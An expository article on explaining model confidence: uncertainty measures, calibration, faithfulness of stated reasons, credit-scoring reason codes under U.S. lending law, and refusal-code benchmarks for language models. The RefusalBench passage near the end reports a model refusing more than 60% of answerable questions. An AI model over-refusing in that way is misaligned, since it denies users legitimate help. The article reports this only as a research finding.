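# Explaining a model's confidence: reason codes, displays, and whether the stated reason is the real one

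## What does it mean to explain a model's confidence?

Many machine-learning systems give an answer together with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. This estimate is the system's confidence, and uncertainty is its opposite. Some systems also give a reason for the confidence. For instance, a fact-checking system might take a claim and two documents, print "supported, 45% sure", and add "because the two documents disagree". That reason is meant to explain the 45%, and it can be false even when the verdict is correct and 45% is a good estimate.

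### Two different questions

Explaining why a model gave an answer is different from explaining why it has a particular level of confidence in that answer. Le (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with a model that predicts, at 70% confidence, that an employee will leave a company. Someone may ask why the model predicts "leave" and not "stay", and one explanation is that it would have predicted "stay" if the employee had been 45 instead of 25. Someone who accepts the prediction may still ask why the confidence is 70% and not 40%. It would have been 40% if the employee's daily rate had been 400 instead of 300. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) keep the two questions separate by searching for small changes to the input that move the confidence past a chosen threshold without changing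 the predicted class.

In the fact-checking case, the verdict might be "supported" because the first document describes a trial in which a treatment worked, and the confidence might be only 45% because the second describes a trial in which it failed. A sentence about the first trial could explain the verdict well without explaining the 45% confidence. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier fact-checking explanations for this in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, and they built a method called fact-checking CLUE to write sentences about the uncertainty instead.

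Why a model gave an answer and why it has a given level of confidence in that answer are separate questions, but the same computation can produce both the answer and the confidence. A two-class model typically gets both from one probability, so a factor that lowers the confidence far enough will also flip the answer.

### What the number contains

Suppose the fact-checking model chooses among three labels: supports, refutes and neutral. It computes a raw score for each label, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest measure of confidence is the largest of the three. Predictive entropy, which Sun, Warren and colleagues use, is a measure of uncertainty that takes in all of them:

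$$u(X) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,\log P(y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $y$ runs over the labels, and $P(y \mid X)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. For three labels, the maximum is $\log 3$, or about 1.10 nats.

With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the three terms are 0.0948, 0.1498 and 0.1498, so the entropy is about 0.39. With 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 they are 0.3593, 0.3593 and 0.2303, which makes about 0.95. Le and colleagues mention further ways to define a confidence score, among them the margin, meaning the gap between the two highest probabilities. The measures don't always agree:

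| Probabilities | Largest probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 / 0.275 / 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.00 | 1.10 |

If an edit to the input takes the model from the second row to the third, its largest probability stays the same, but it becomes more confident as measured by the margin and less confident as measured by entropy. So "why is the model unsure?" has no definite answer until someone chooses a measure, and a reason that is correct for the margin may be wrong for entropy.

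Now suppose the second row gives the probabilities behind "supported, 45% sure", with "supported" ahead of "refuted" by a margin that disappears in rounding. Two different inputs could produce those probabilities. In one, the documents describe two careful trials with opposite results. In the other, both documents are vague, and each mentions the treatment and hints at an effect without giving its direction. (Nothing in the mathematics forces vague documents to push the model towards "neutral", though they may often do so.) The entropy is about 0.95 in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities. Printing all three probabilities wouldn't distinguish the cases either, since those are also identical.

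The difference matters because the reader should find out which trial is better in the first case and look for another document in the second. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues more generally that a single score is insufficient because a model can be uncertain for different reasons, such as ambiguity in the question (a form of aleatoric uncertainty) or a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The reason has to come from somewhere other than the score, so it needs to be checked separately.

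### Whether the number is right

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

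$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite set of predictions can establish this exactly, so researchers sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. Say a system makes 200 predictions. Half have an average confidence of 0.8, and 70 of those are right, a gap of 0.10. The other half have an average confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

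A model can have a low calibration error and still report fairly useless confidence. Yona and colleagues point out that a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. This form of the error also covers only the label the model picked, a condition that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes as weaker but more practical than a check on the whole distribution. Entropy uses the whole distribution, so a low calibration error is not evidence that the entropy is reliable. The formula also doesn't include the reasons, so shuffling them at random among the 200 predictions would leave the error at 0.05.

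### Whether the number shown is the model's own

In the example so far the system prints a probability straight from the model. A language model that writes "I'm fairly sure" is in a different position, because it generates those words like any other text. Internal confidence is confidence measured from the model's probabilities, its repeated answers or its activations (the intermediate values in its computation), whatever its words express. Agreement between the expressed confidence and the internal confidence is faithful calibration. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores it for a response made up of $N$ assertions as

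$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

where dec is how decisively the wording puts assertion $A_n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and conf is the internal confidence in it. If a model writes a flat "the claim is true", with a decisiveness of 0.95, while its internal confidence is 0.45, the gap is 0.50 and so is the score.

A model could be internally certain of a falsehood, state it with certainty, and score a perfect 1, because this formula does not measure whether the answer is true. Internal confidence is also difficult to measure in practice. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a proxy that depends on the estimator, so a sentence that matches the label probabilities may not match the rate at which the model repeats its answer.

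### Whether the reason is the cause

The remaining agreement is between the stated reason and whatever produced the confidence. "Because the two documents disagree" is a causal claim, and it needs a meaning of "cause" that someone could test. Manipulability theories of causation supply one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, their core idea is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. Applied to the fact-checker: change the documents so that they no longer disagree, run the model again, and see whether the confidence moves. If it stays at 45%, the disagreement wasn't the cause in this case, however obvious it is to a reader. (The next paragraphs qualify this slightly.)

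The words "in the right way" matter because an observed correlation can be poor evidence about what a change would do. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its dial can't bring on a storm, because air pressure drives both. Philosophers call a suitably clean change an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for one. For the fact-checker, they are roughly these. The edit alone must settle whether the documents disagree. It must not affect the confidence by some other route, as it would if the rewritten passage contained an unfamiliar drug name. The choice of which cases to edit must not depend on anything else that affects confidence, so an experimenter shouldn't edit only the easy claims. And the other causes of the confidence, such as the length of the documents, must stay the same. Edits to ordinary prose easily break one of these conditions,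 because it is hard to remove a contradiction without changing anything else.

Causes can also overlap. If the documents disagree and are also vague, and either defect is enough to hold the confidence at 45%, then repairing only one of them changes nothing. A tester who tried only single repairs would wrongly conclude that neither defect mattered. The size of an effect also depends on the other features of the case. Removing a disagreement might raise the confidence by 35 points for one claim and by 5 for another, so an average over many cases can't fully confirm the reason given for a particular one.

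A system's stated confidence can match both its internal confidence and its accuracy even when the reason it gives is false. For example, a fact-checker might print its label probability unaltered, so the confidence shown is the internal confidence. When it prints 45%, it is right 45% of the time, and it does as well at other levels. A separate component looks for contradictions and, when it finds one, adds "because the two documents disagree". But the model's probability depends on how long the documents are. Contested claims tend to attract both long documents and contradictory ones, and they are harder to judge, so a confidence driven by length can still match the accuracy.

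Someone who looked through the outputs would often find low confidence attributed to a contradiction between the documents, and would probably believe it. Then a tester removes the contradiction from one pair of documents but keeps their length, and the confidence stays at 45%. When the tester restores the contradiction and cuts the padding, the confidence rises to 80%. The documents' length was lowering the confidence, and contradictions merely tended to appear in longer documents. When two short documents contradict each other, the system may therefore report high confidence, and a reader who trusted the stated reason would take that as a sign that the sources agree.

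A correct reason can also accompany a badly calibrated number. For example, a contradiction might really lower a system's confidence from 80% to 45%, even though the system's answers at 45% confidence are right 70% of the time. If the displayed number differs from the internal one, we also have to ask which one the reason explains, because a written "90% sure" and an internal 45% can have different causes.

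### Faithful and plausible reasons

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what caused the output in the model's computation, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They also argue that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

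They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet by design the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, as a third property beside faithfulness and plausibility.

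Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which is broader than whether it names a cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) brings the two ideas closer together by calling an explanation faithful when the role it attributes to an internal state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. Under either definition, it makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. If the confidence fell by 35 points and disagreement among the documents accounts for 5 of them, "because the documents disagree" names a real cause but is still misleading. The degree of faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the available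 tests are proxies that can give different results.

### The forms a reason can take

One form of explanation is the reason code, an entry from a fixed list, such as "sources conflict" or "too little information". The system can give only the reasons that someone listed in advance, so if document length drives its confidence and the list has no entry for length, every available code is wrong.

An input attribution marks or scores parts of the input. It is an uncertainty attribution when the scores show how much each part raised or lowered the model's uncertainty. Such an attribution can mark "worked" in one document and "failed" in the other, but separate scores for each word don't show that the two words contradict each other. Sun describes this limit for explanations of a model's answers, and describes methods that get around it by scoring pairs of words or phrases.

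A contextual explanation is a reason written for the case at hand, such as "the 2019 trial found a benefit and the larger 2022 trial did not". It can describe how the documents relate, but it can just as fluently cite something that played no part in the computation. A specific reason is more informative if true, but it also gives a tester more to check. A tester can check the code "sources conflict" with one edit that removes the conflict. The sentence about the trials implies that these two results affected the model's confidence, and perhaps that the size of the second trial did too, which would need a separate edit to check.

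## How do reason codes work in credit scoring?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must either give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them they have a right to ask for them. Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Lenders have long relied on credit scores, so scoring systems return a few reason codes with each score. Each code stands for a phrase such as "length of credit history", and the lender prints the phrases in a letter called an adverse action notice.

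Reason codes explain the score but not how confident the system is in it. A credit score usually reflects the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). Suppose a missed payment raises that probability from 20% to 30% for one applicant and from 80% to 90% for another. If we treat each score as a prediction, the missed payment lowers confidence in the first applicant's prediction, "will repay", from 80% to 70%, and raises confidence in the second's, "will default", from 80% to 90%. Both applicants could get the same code. The code also doesn't show whether the 30% is a good estimate, which may depend on whether the lender had twenty years of records or three months.

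Credit reason codes are still a useful example for anyone who wants a system to give reasons for its confidence. For decades, lenders have had to pick accurate reasons from short lists, and with the simplest scoring systems anyone can redo the arithmetic by hand.

### Points and shortfalls

A points scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe how the points are calculated in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The lender sorts each factor into categories, such as bands of credit use, and measures how common each category is among past defaulters relative to people who repaid. The lender then multiplies this measure, called the weight of evidence, by a coefficient from a regression. We assume here that more points are better and that the lender refuses anyone below a pass mark.

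To choose the codes, the system has to work out which factors cost the applicant the most points, and that requires a comparison. Here is an invented applicant:

| Factor | Points held | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from maximum | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Credit use | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Length of history | 20 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
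| Total | 110 | 245 | 170 | 135 | 60 |

The main reason is credit use, followed by payment history and then length of history, when each is measured from the maximum. Measuring from the average instead reverses this order.

Both rankings are correct. The applicant's score would rise by 60 points if they had the maximum points for credit use, and by 15 if they had the average. Both rankings also pass the usual causal test of changing the factor and seeing how the output changes. The test gives different answers because the tester has to choose the factor's new value.

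If the applicant has $p_j$ points on factor $j$ and the comparison value is $r_j$, the shortfall is $r_j - p_j$, and the shortfalls add up to the whole gap in score. Switching the comparison value from the average to the maximum adds the difference between the two to each shortfall, which for every applicant is 20 points for payment history, 45 for credit use and 10 for length of history. The larger increase for credit use makes it more likely to be the main reason. Someone with exactly average points on every factor would get "credit use" as their main reason when compared with the maximum, but would have no shortfall when compared with the average.

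A third comparison is with people who only just passed. Say the pass mark is 150 and these people average 85 points for payment history, 40 for credit use and 30 for length of history. The shortfalls are then 25, 10 and 10, and payment history is the main reason. Each of the three factors has now come first for the same applicant with the same score. (With three factors a lender could simply list them all. A real system usually has more factors than a notice has room for, so the order determines which ones the applicant never hears about.)

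### What Regulation B requires

Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9*, the part on notices, requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. When a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender can name only factors in that system, and it can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

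Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. They also cite the purpose of the law. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less likely to discriminate. A lender could defeat that purpose by giving an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic, such as the applicant's race.

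The commentary also applies the requirement to decisions with more than one stage. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons given must be factors the officer assessed, whether or not the score also used them.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to rank the factors. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. The CFPB's two methods give different main reasons on the invented scorecard. The commentary doesn't mention ranking factors by their shortfall from the maximum, so a lender that used this method would have to show that its results were similar enough. That would be difficult on this scorecard, where the method ranks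 credit use first and neither of the CFPB's methods does, though it might be easy on another.

The regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

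Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that hurt the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must still give reasons for the refusal itself under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), because its decision may depend on more than the score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the FCRA notice as a way to alert consumers that negative information was behind the decision, and the ECOA notice as a protection against discrimination that makes lending more transparent.

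Regulation B includes sample forms that lenders may use, with a checklist of common reasons. CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002*, checked in August 2026, still contains ten such forms. The checklist is only illustrative, so if the real reason isn't on it, ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the rule. The lender has to change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in.

In the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a banker asked whether to use the stock phrase "insufficient income" to explain why the bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score and enough income, but the bank couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The column advised against the phrase because the applicant's current income was sufficient, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.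 That wording describes something the bank didn't know rather than the applicant's finances, so it is closer to a reason for low confidence than most credit codes are. It also gives the applicant a better idea of what evidence to bring next time.

### Two circulars on complex models, both withdrawn

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to machine learning. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), gave complex models no exemption. A lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. An endnote covered explanation methods applied to a finished model from the outside. These methods only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB warned may not be possible for less interpretable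 models.

The second, Circular 2023-03, concerned the checklist and appeared in the Federal Register (2024). Under this circular, the rule against ticking the closest reason also covers lenders whose models use unusual data. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

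The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency wrote that it would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, still lists both as withdrawn, and Shanklin and colleagues also describe them as withdrawn.

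Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but without the circulars they no longer have the CFPB's worked examples or its explicit warning about approximations. The circulars were policy statements that didn't bind lenders, and their main points rested on the Act, the regulation and the commentary. In April 2026 the CFPB published a major revision of Regulation B. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, its core changes were to remove liability for practices that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, narrow the rule against discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements survived.

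Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. Customers could then find a wrong entry that a short list of reasons would miss, but they couldn't tell from the data alone which items mattered.

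### When the factors don't simply add up

On a points scorecard, a given level of credit use earns the same points whatever else is in the file. Many newer credit models don't work this way. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, combine many small decision trees, and the effect of credit use can depend on payment history or the age of the file. The amount that one factor lowers the score is then no longer a single value, because it depends on which other factors have already changed.

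Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to handle this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their method starts with an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. It records how much each switch worsens the score, then averages each factor's effect over every possible order to get its contribution. This is Baseline Shapley, a version of the Shapley value from game theory. The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores, and the factors with the largest contributions become the reasons. On an additive scorecard, the order makes no difference, so the method gives the ordinary shortfalls.

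Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the averaging leaves out the factors that would lower the applicant's risk most if fixed. They measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The method gives the full 4 to whichever of the two interacting factors it switches second and zero to the other, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no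 reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by how much the score would improve if the applicant fixed only that factor would solve this case, but it misses overlapping causes. If an applicant has two bad factors and either is enough to trigger a penalty of 4, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking credits neither. Baseline Shapley gives each factor 2, as before. A contribution of 2 can therefore belong to a factor that would remove the whole penalty if fixed alone, or to one that would change nothing if fixed alone.

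Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law settles which ranking is right. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is good if "principal reason" means the largest share of responsibility for the gap in score. But the notice is also meant to help people improve their record or correct mistakes, and ranking reasons by share of responsibility can be wrong for that purpose.

### Related measurements and a single phrase

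Credit files also contain measurements that overlap. Credit use, for instance, is the balance on a person's cards divided by their limit. A method that swaps in the reference's balance but keeps the applicant's own limit and credit use creates a file that nobody could have, and the model's output on such a file tells us little. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the three measurements as one block and always replacing them together. (They don't check whether a combination of different blocks is plausible.)

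Grouping measurements also suits notices, because lenders need readable phrases that each cover many measurements. But the lender still has to choose the wording after calculating the block's contribution. A large contribution could come from a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit, and an applicant told "balance too high" would respond differently from one told "limit too low". Calculating a contribution for each measurement and adding them up isn't a safe substitute, because the total generally differs from the block's contribution.

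When factors overlap, what a model uses can also differ from what adds information about the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov define a factor's conditional weight of evidence as the change in the log-odds of default from learning that factor when the rest of the file is already known. If people with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time and learning this applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. If a file has two copies of the same record of late payments, each copy has zero conditional weight of evidence because the other already contains the information, but the model may still use one of them heavily. Regulation B concerns the factors the lender scored, so the notice should report what the model used, even when it adds little to what the rest of the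 file shows about the risk.

### How often the comparison changes the reason

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference matters. They simulated five populations of 300,000 credit files each, using their own risk formula so that they knew every applicant's true risk. They trained gradient-boosted trees on part of the data, set the pass mark to refuse the riskiest 20%, and calculated Baseline Shapley contributions for 400 refused applicants in each population. The factors formed six blocks. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen once at random and once by picking those whom the model's trees sorted most like the refused applicant.

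Switching from the random group to the similar group changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the comparison group fixed and replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the main reason considerably more than the model's errors did.

One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a card limit of about $31,000:

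| | Applicant | Random near-passing group | Similar near-passing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Credit use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log-odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used just as much of its credit as the applicant did but had far fewer late payments, so late payments account for the gap. Their contribution is larger than the total gap because other factors partly offset it. The similar group had its own late payments and used about half as much credit, so card borrowing ranks first. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant for having an unusually large change, so most changes are smaller. The 32% also overstates the effect on actual notices, because a notice can list four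 reasons, and with only six blocks many applicants would see mostly the same factors in a different order.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark, because the notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo paper allows this choice but illustrates the method with a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each measurement. Shanklin and colleagues' argument counts against such a profile, and it seems to count against the average of all applicants too, although the commentary accepts that average as a reference. The argument doesn't favor either of the two groups in the simulation, because everyone in both had narrowly passed. The commentary's first method is closer to the random group, because it averages over people near the pass mark regardless of how much they resemble the applicant.

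### What applicants can learn from a code

An accurate code can still mislead the person who receives it. In the comparison with the random group, file age was the second-largest reason for refusing the applicant in the table, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated formula deliberately treats people with young files as less risky at high levels of credit use, so this applicant's long history counted against them. A lender could print "length of credit history" and comply with the commentary, which doesn't require the direction of the effect. The applicant would probably conclude that their history was too short, or that the lender had mixed up the files. Long histories may rarely hurt anyone in real lending, but a model with interactions can produce reversals like this, and a code without a direction doesn't reveal them.

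The commentary's advice on the number of reasons is also a claim about what applicants understand, and the CFPB cites no evidence for it there. Neither the simulation nor the legal analysis by Shanklin and colleagues involved showing notices to applicants. Shanklin and colleagues mention that FinRegLab, a research organization, has tested tools for producing notices, but against other criteria. Testing a tool can show at most that its reasons match the model, and people may still misread reasons that match.

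A direct test of comprehension would use a model whose behavior the experimenters know. They would give people a file and the resulting notice, then ask which change would have led to approval. Alternatively, they could plant an error in the file and see whether the notice helps people find it. Asking people whether the notice was clear would be a poor substitute, because the applicant with the 24-year-old account could find the phrase "length of credit history" clear and still misunderstand it.

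## Can a fixed list say what kind of uncertainty a model has?

A system can also use a list of codes, like those for credit scores, to give reasons for its confidence. Suppose an app identifies animals in photographs and, when it is unsure, shows one of five codes: "poor image", "unfamiliar animal", "ambiguous picture", "conflicting evidence" or "missing information". The user's best next step depends on the code. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) contrast an unfamiliar object in plain view with an object that the picture doesn't show. It makes sense to ask a person about the unfamiliar object, because they may recognize it. Nobody can identify the hidden object from that picture, so the user has to take another picture.

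A fixed list of reasons can be connected to a model's confidence in two ways. The system can use rules to derive the confidence level from the reasons, or a model can produce the level and separate tests can pick a reason for it from the list.

### When the reasons set the level

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is, on four levels from "high" to "very low". Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high". Reviewers can lower the rating on five grounds: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question), imprecision, and publication bias. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. If reviewers lower a rating from "high" to "moderate" because of inconsistent results, the inconsistency caused the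 final rating, because it would otherwise have stayed at "high".

Reasons like these are guaranteed to be the real reasons for the level, provided that people apply the rules in order. Someone who decides on "low" first and then looks for reasons can fill in the same form, but those reasons didn't determine the level. The rules also don't guarantee that the reasons are factually correct or that the levels are calibrated. Suppose the animal app started every photo at "high" and took off one level for blur. "Medium, because the photo is blurred" would correctly explain the rating even if the app had mistaken fog for blur, and even if most of its "medium" answers were wrong.

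The Python library doubtlab has a list of rule-based "reasons" for doubting an example in a dataset. These are some of them, with their default thresholds:

| Reason | When it fires |
|---|---|
| ProbaReason | The highest probability is 0.55 or less |
| MarginConfidenceReason | The two highest probabilities differ by less than 0.2 |
| DisagreeReason | Two models predict different labels |
| OutlierReason | An outlier detector flags the input |
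| LongConfidenceReason | A label other than the recorded one gets a probability above 0.2 |
| RandomReason | At random, for 1% of examples |

LongConfidenceReason needs a recorded label, so it can help someone clean a dataset but can't explain a prediction about a new photo. The two rules based only on probabilities can disagree because the largest probability and the margin are different measures of confidence. RandomReason is a good control because a reason that finds no more errors than random selection isn't worth showing.

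Every flag correctly reports that its rule fired, but some flags wouldn't explain a classifier's confidence. "The highest probability is low" only repeats that the model is unsure. OutlierReason is more informative, but it comes from a detector that doesn't use the classifier. If a developer prints "unusual input" beside the classifier's 45%, the reader will take the unusual input as the cause of the 45%, though the rule doesn't establish that it is.

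### When a separate test picks the reason

Suppose someone photographs an animal that wasn't in the app's training data, and the photo is blurred. A blur detector makes the app show "poor image". The photo is indeed poor, but if the app's confidence would be just as low for a sharp photo of the same animal, blur doesn't explain the low confidence. The user will take a second photo and get another useless answer.

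*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what to tell the user. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system gives that uncertainty as the explanation instead of explaining the prediction, on the reasoning that the model has seen too little data for an explanation of the prediction to be relevant. Otherwise, it shows a counterfactual when aleatoric uncertainty is high and a ranking of important features when it is low. In the paper's experiments, cases with higher aleatoric uncertainty had counterfactuals closer to the original input, and cases with lower aleatoric uncertainty had more stable feature rankings. These results are a good reason to choose explanations this way, but they don't show that more data would help when the epistemic estimate is high.

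Another approach gets the reason from the model's own probabilities by grouping the classes. *Uncertainty Fingerprints* adds up a model's confidence over a human-made hierarchy of concepts. If the app gives 0.45 to "leopard" and 0.45 to "jaguar", it gives at least 0.90 to "big cat", but if it gives 0.45 to "leopard" and 0.45 to "giraffe", the probability is still divided at that level. The entropy over individual species could be identical in the two cases, but "unsure which big cat" is a much more useful message than "unsure". The message can't contradict the confidence in the way a blur detector can, because both come from the same probabilities. But it doesn't explain why the probability is divided. The app might split its probability between a leopard and a jaguar because its training data contained few jaguars, because the photo is blurred, or because both animals are in it.

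### Lists for language models

Researchers have recently proposed several lists of reasons why a language model might be unsure or decline to answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses six refusal codes for models that answer questions from supplied documents: the text is ambiguous, contradicts itself, or lacks a needed fact; or the question has a false premise, asks for a different level of detail than is available, or asks for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle.

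The researchers tested the codes by deliberately introducing the defects. For the single-document test, they started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. Language models then rewrote the questions or documents, following 176 recipes at three levels of severity. A mild defect should leave the question answerable, while a medium or severe one should make the model refuse and give the matching code. The researchers kept a rewrite only if every checking model approved it. A human expert reviewed 180 of the rewrites they kept and approved 93.1%.

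The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right refusal code in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. In a second test with several documents per question, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best score for any model was 47.4%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Muhamed and colleagues also found that recognizing when to refuse and identifying the reason are different skills. On the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but its codes were right only 54.1% of the time, and it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. When a model refuses this often, even a correct code is weak evidence of why it refused. The mild defects were meant to be harmless, so the model may have been reacting to almost any oddity in the text. Its code may name a contradiction even though it would have refused without one.

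All six codes describe a defect in the question or the documents, so none fits a model that can't do the task. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) attributes uncertainty to missing documents, an ambiguous question or insufficient ability. Its benchmark assigns a cause by changing what the model receives. If the model fails even with documents that contain the answer, the cause is insufficient ability. If it fails after a change in the documents, the cause is missing documents. If it fails on an ambiguous question but succeeds after a clarification, the cause is ambiguity. The cause therefore depends on the model as well as the question, which seems right, since one model may lack the ability to answer a question that another fails only when a document is missing. But the procedure explains only failures, and a model can also be unsure of an answer it gets right.

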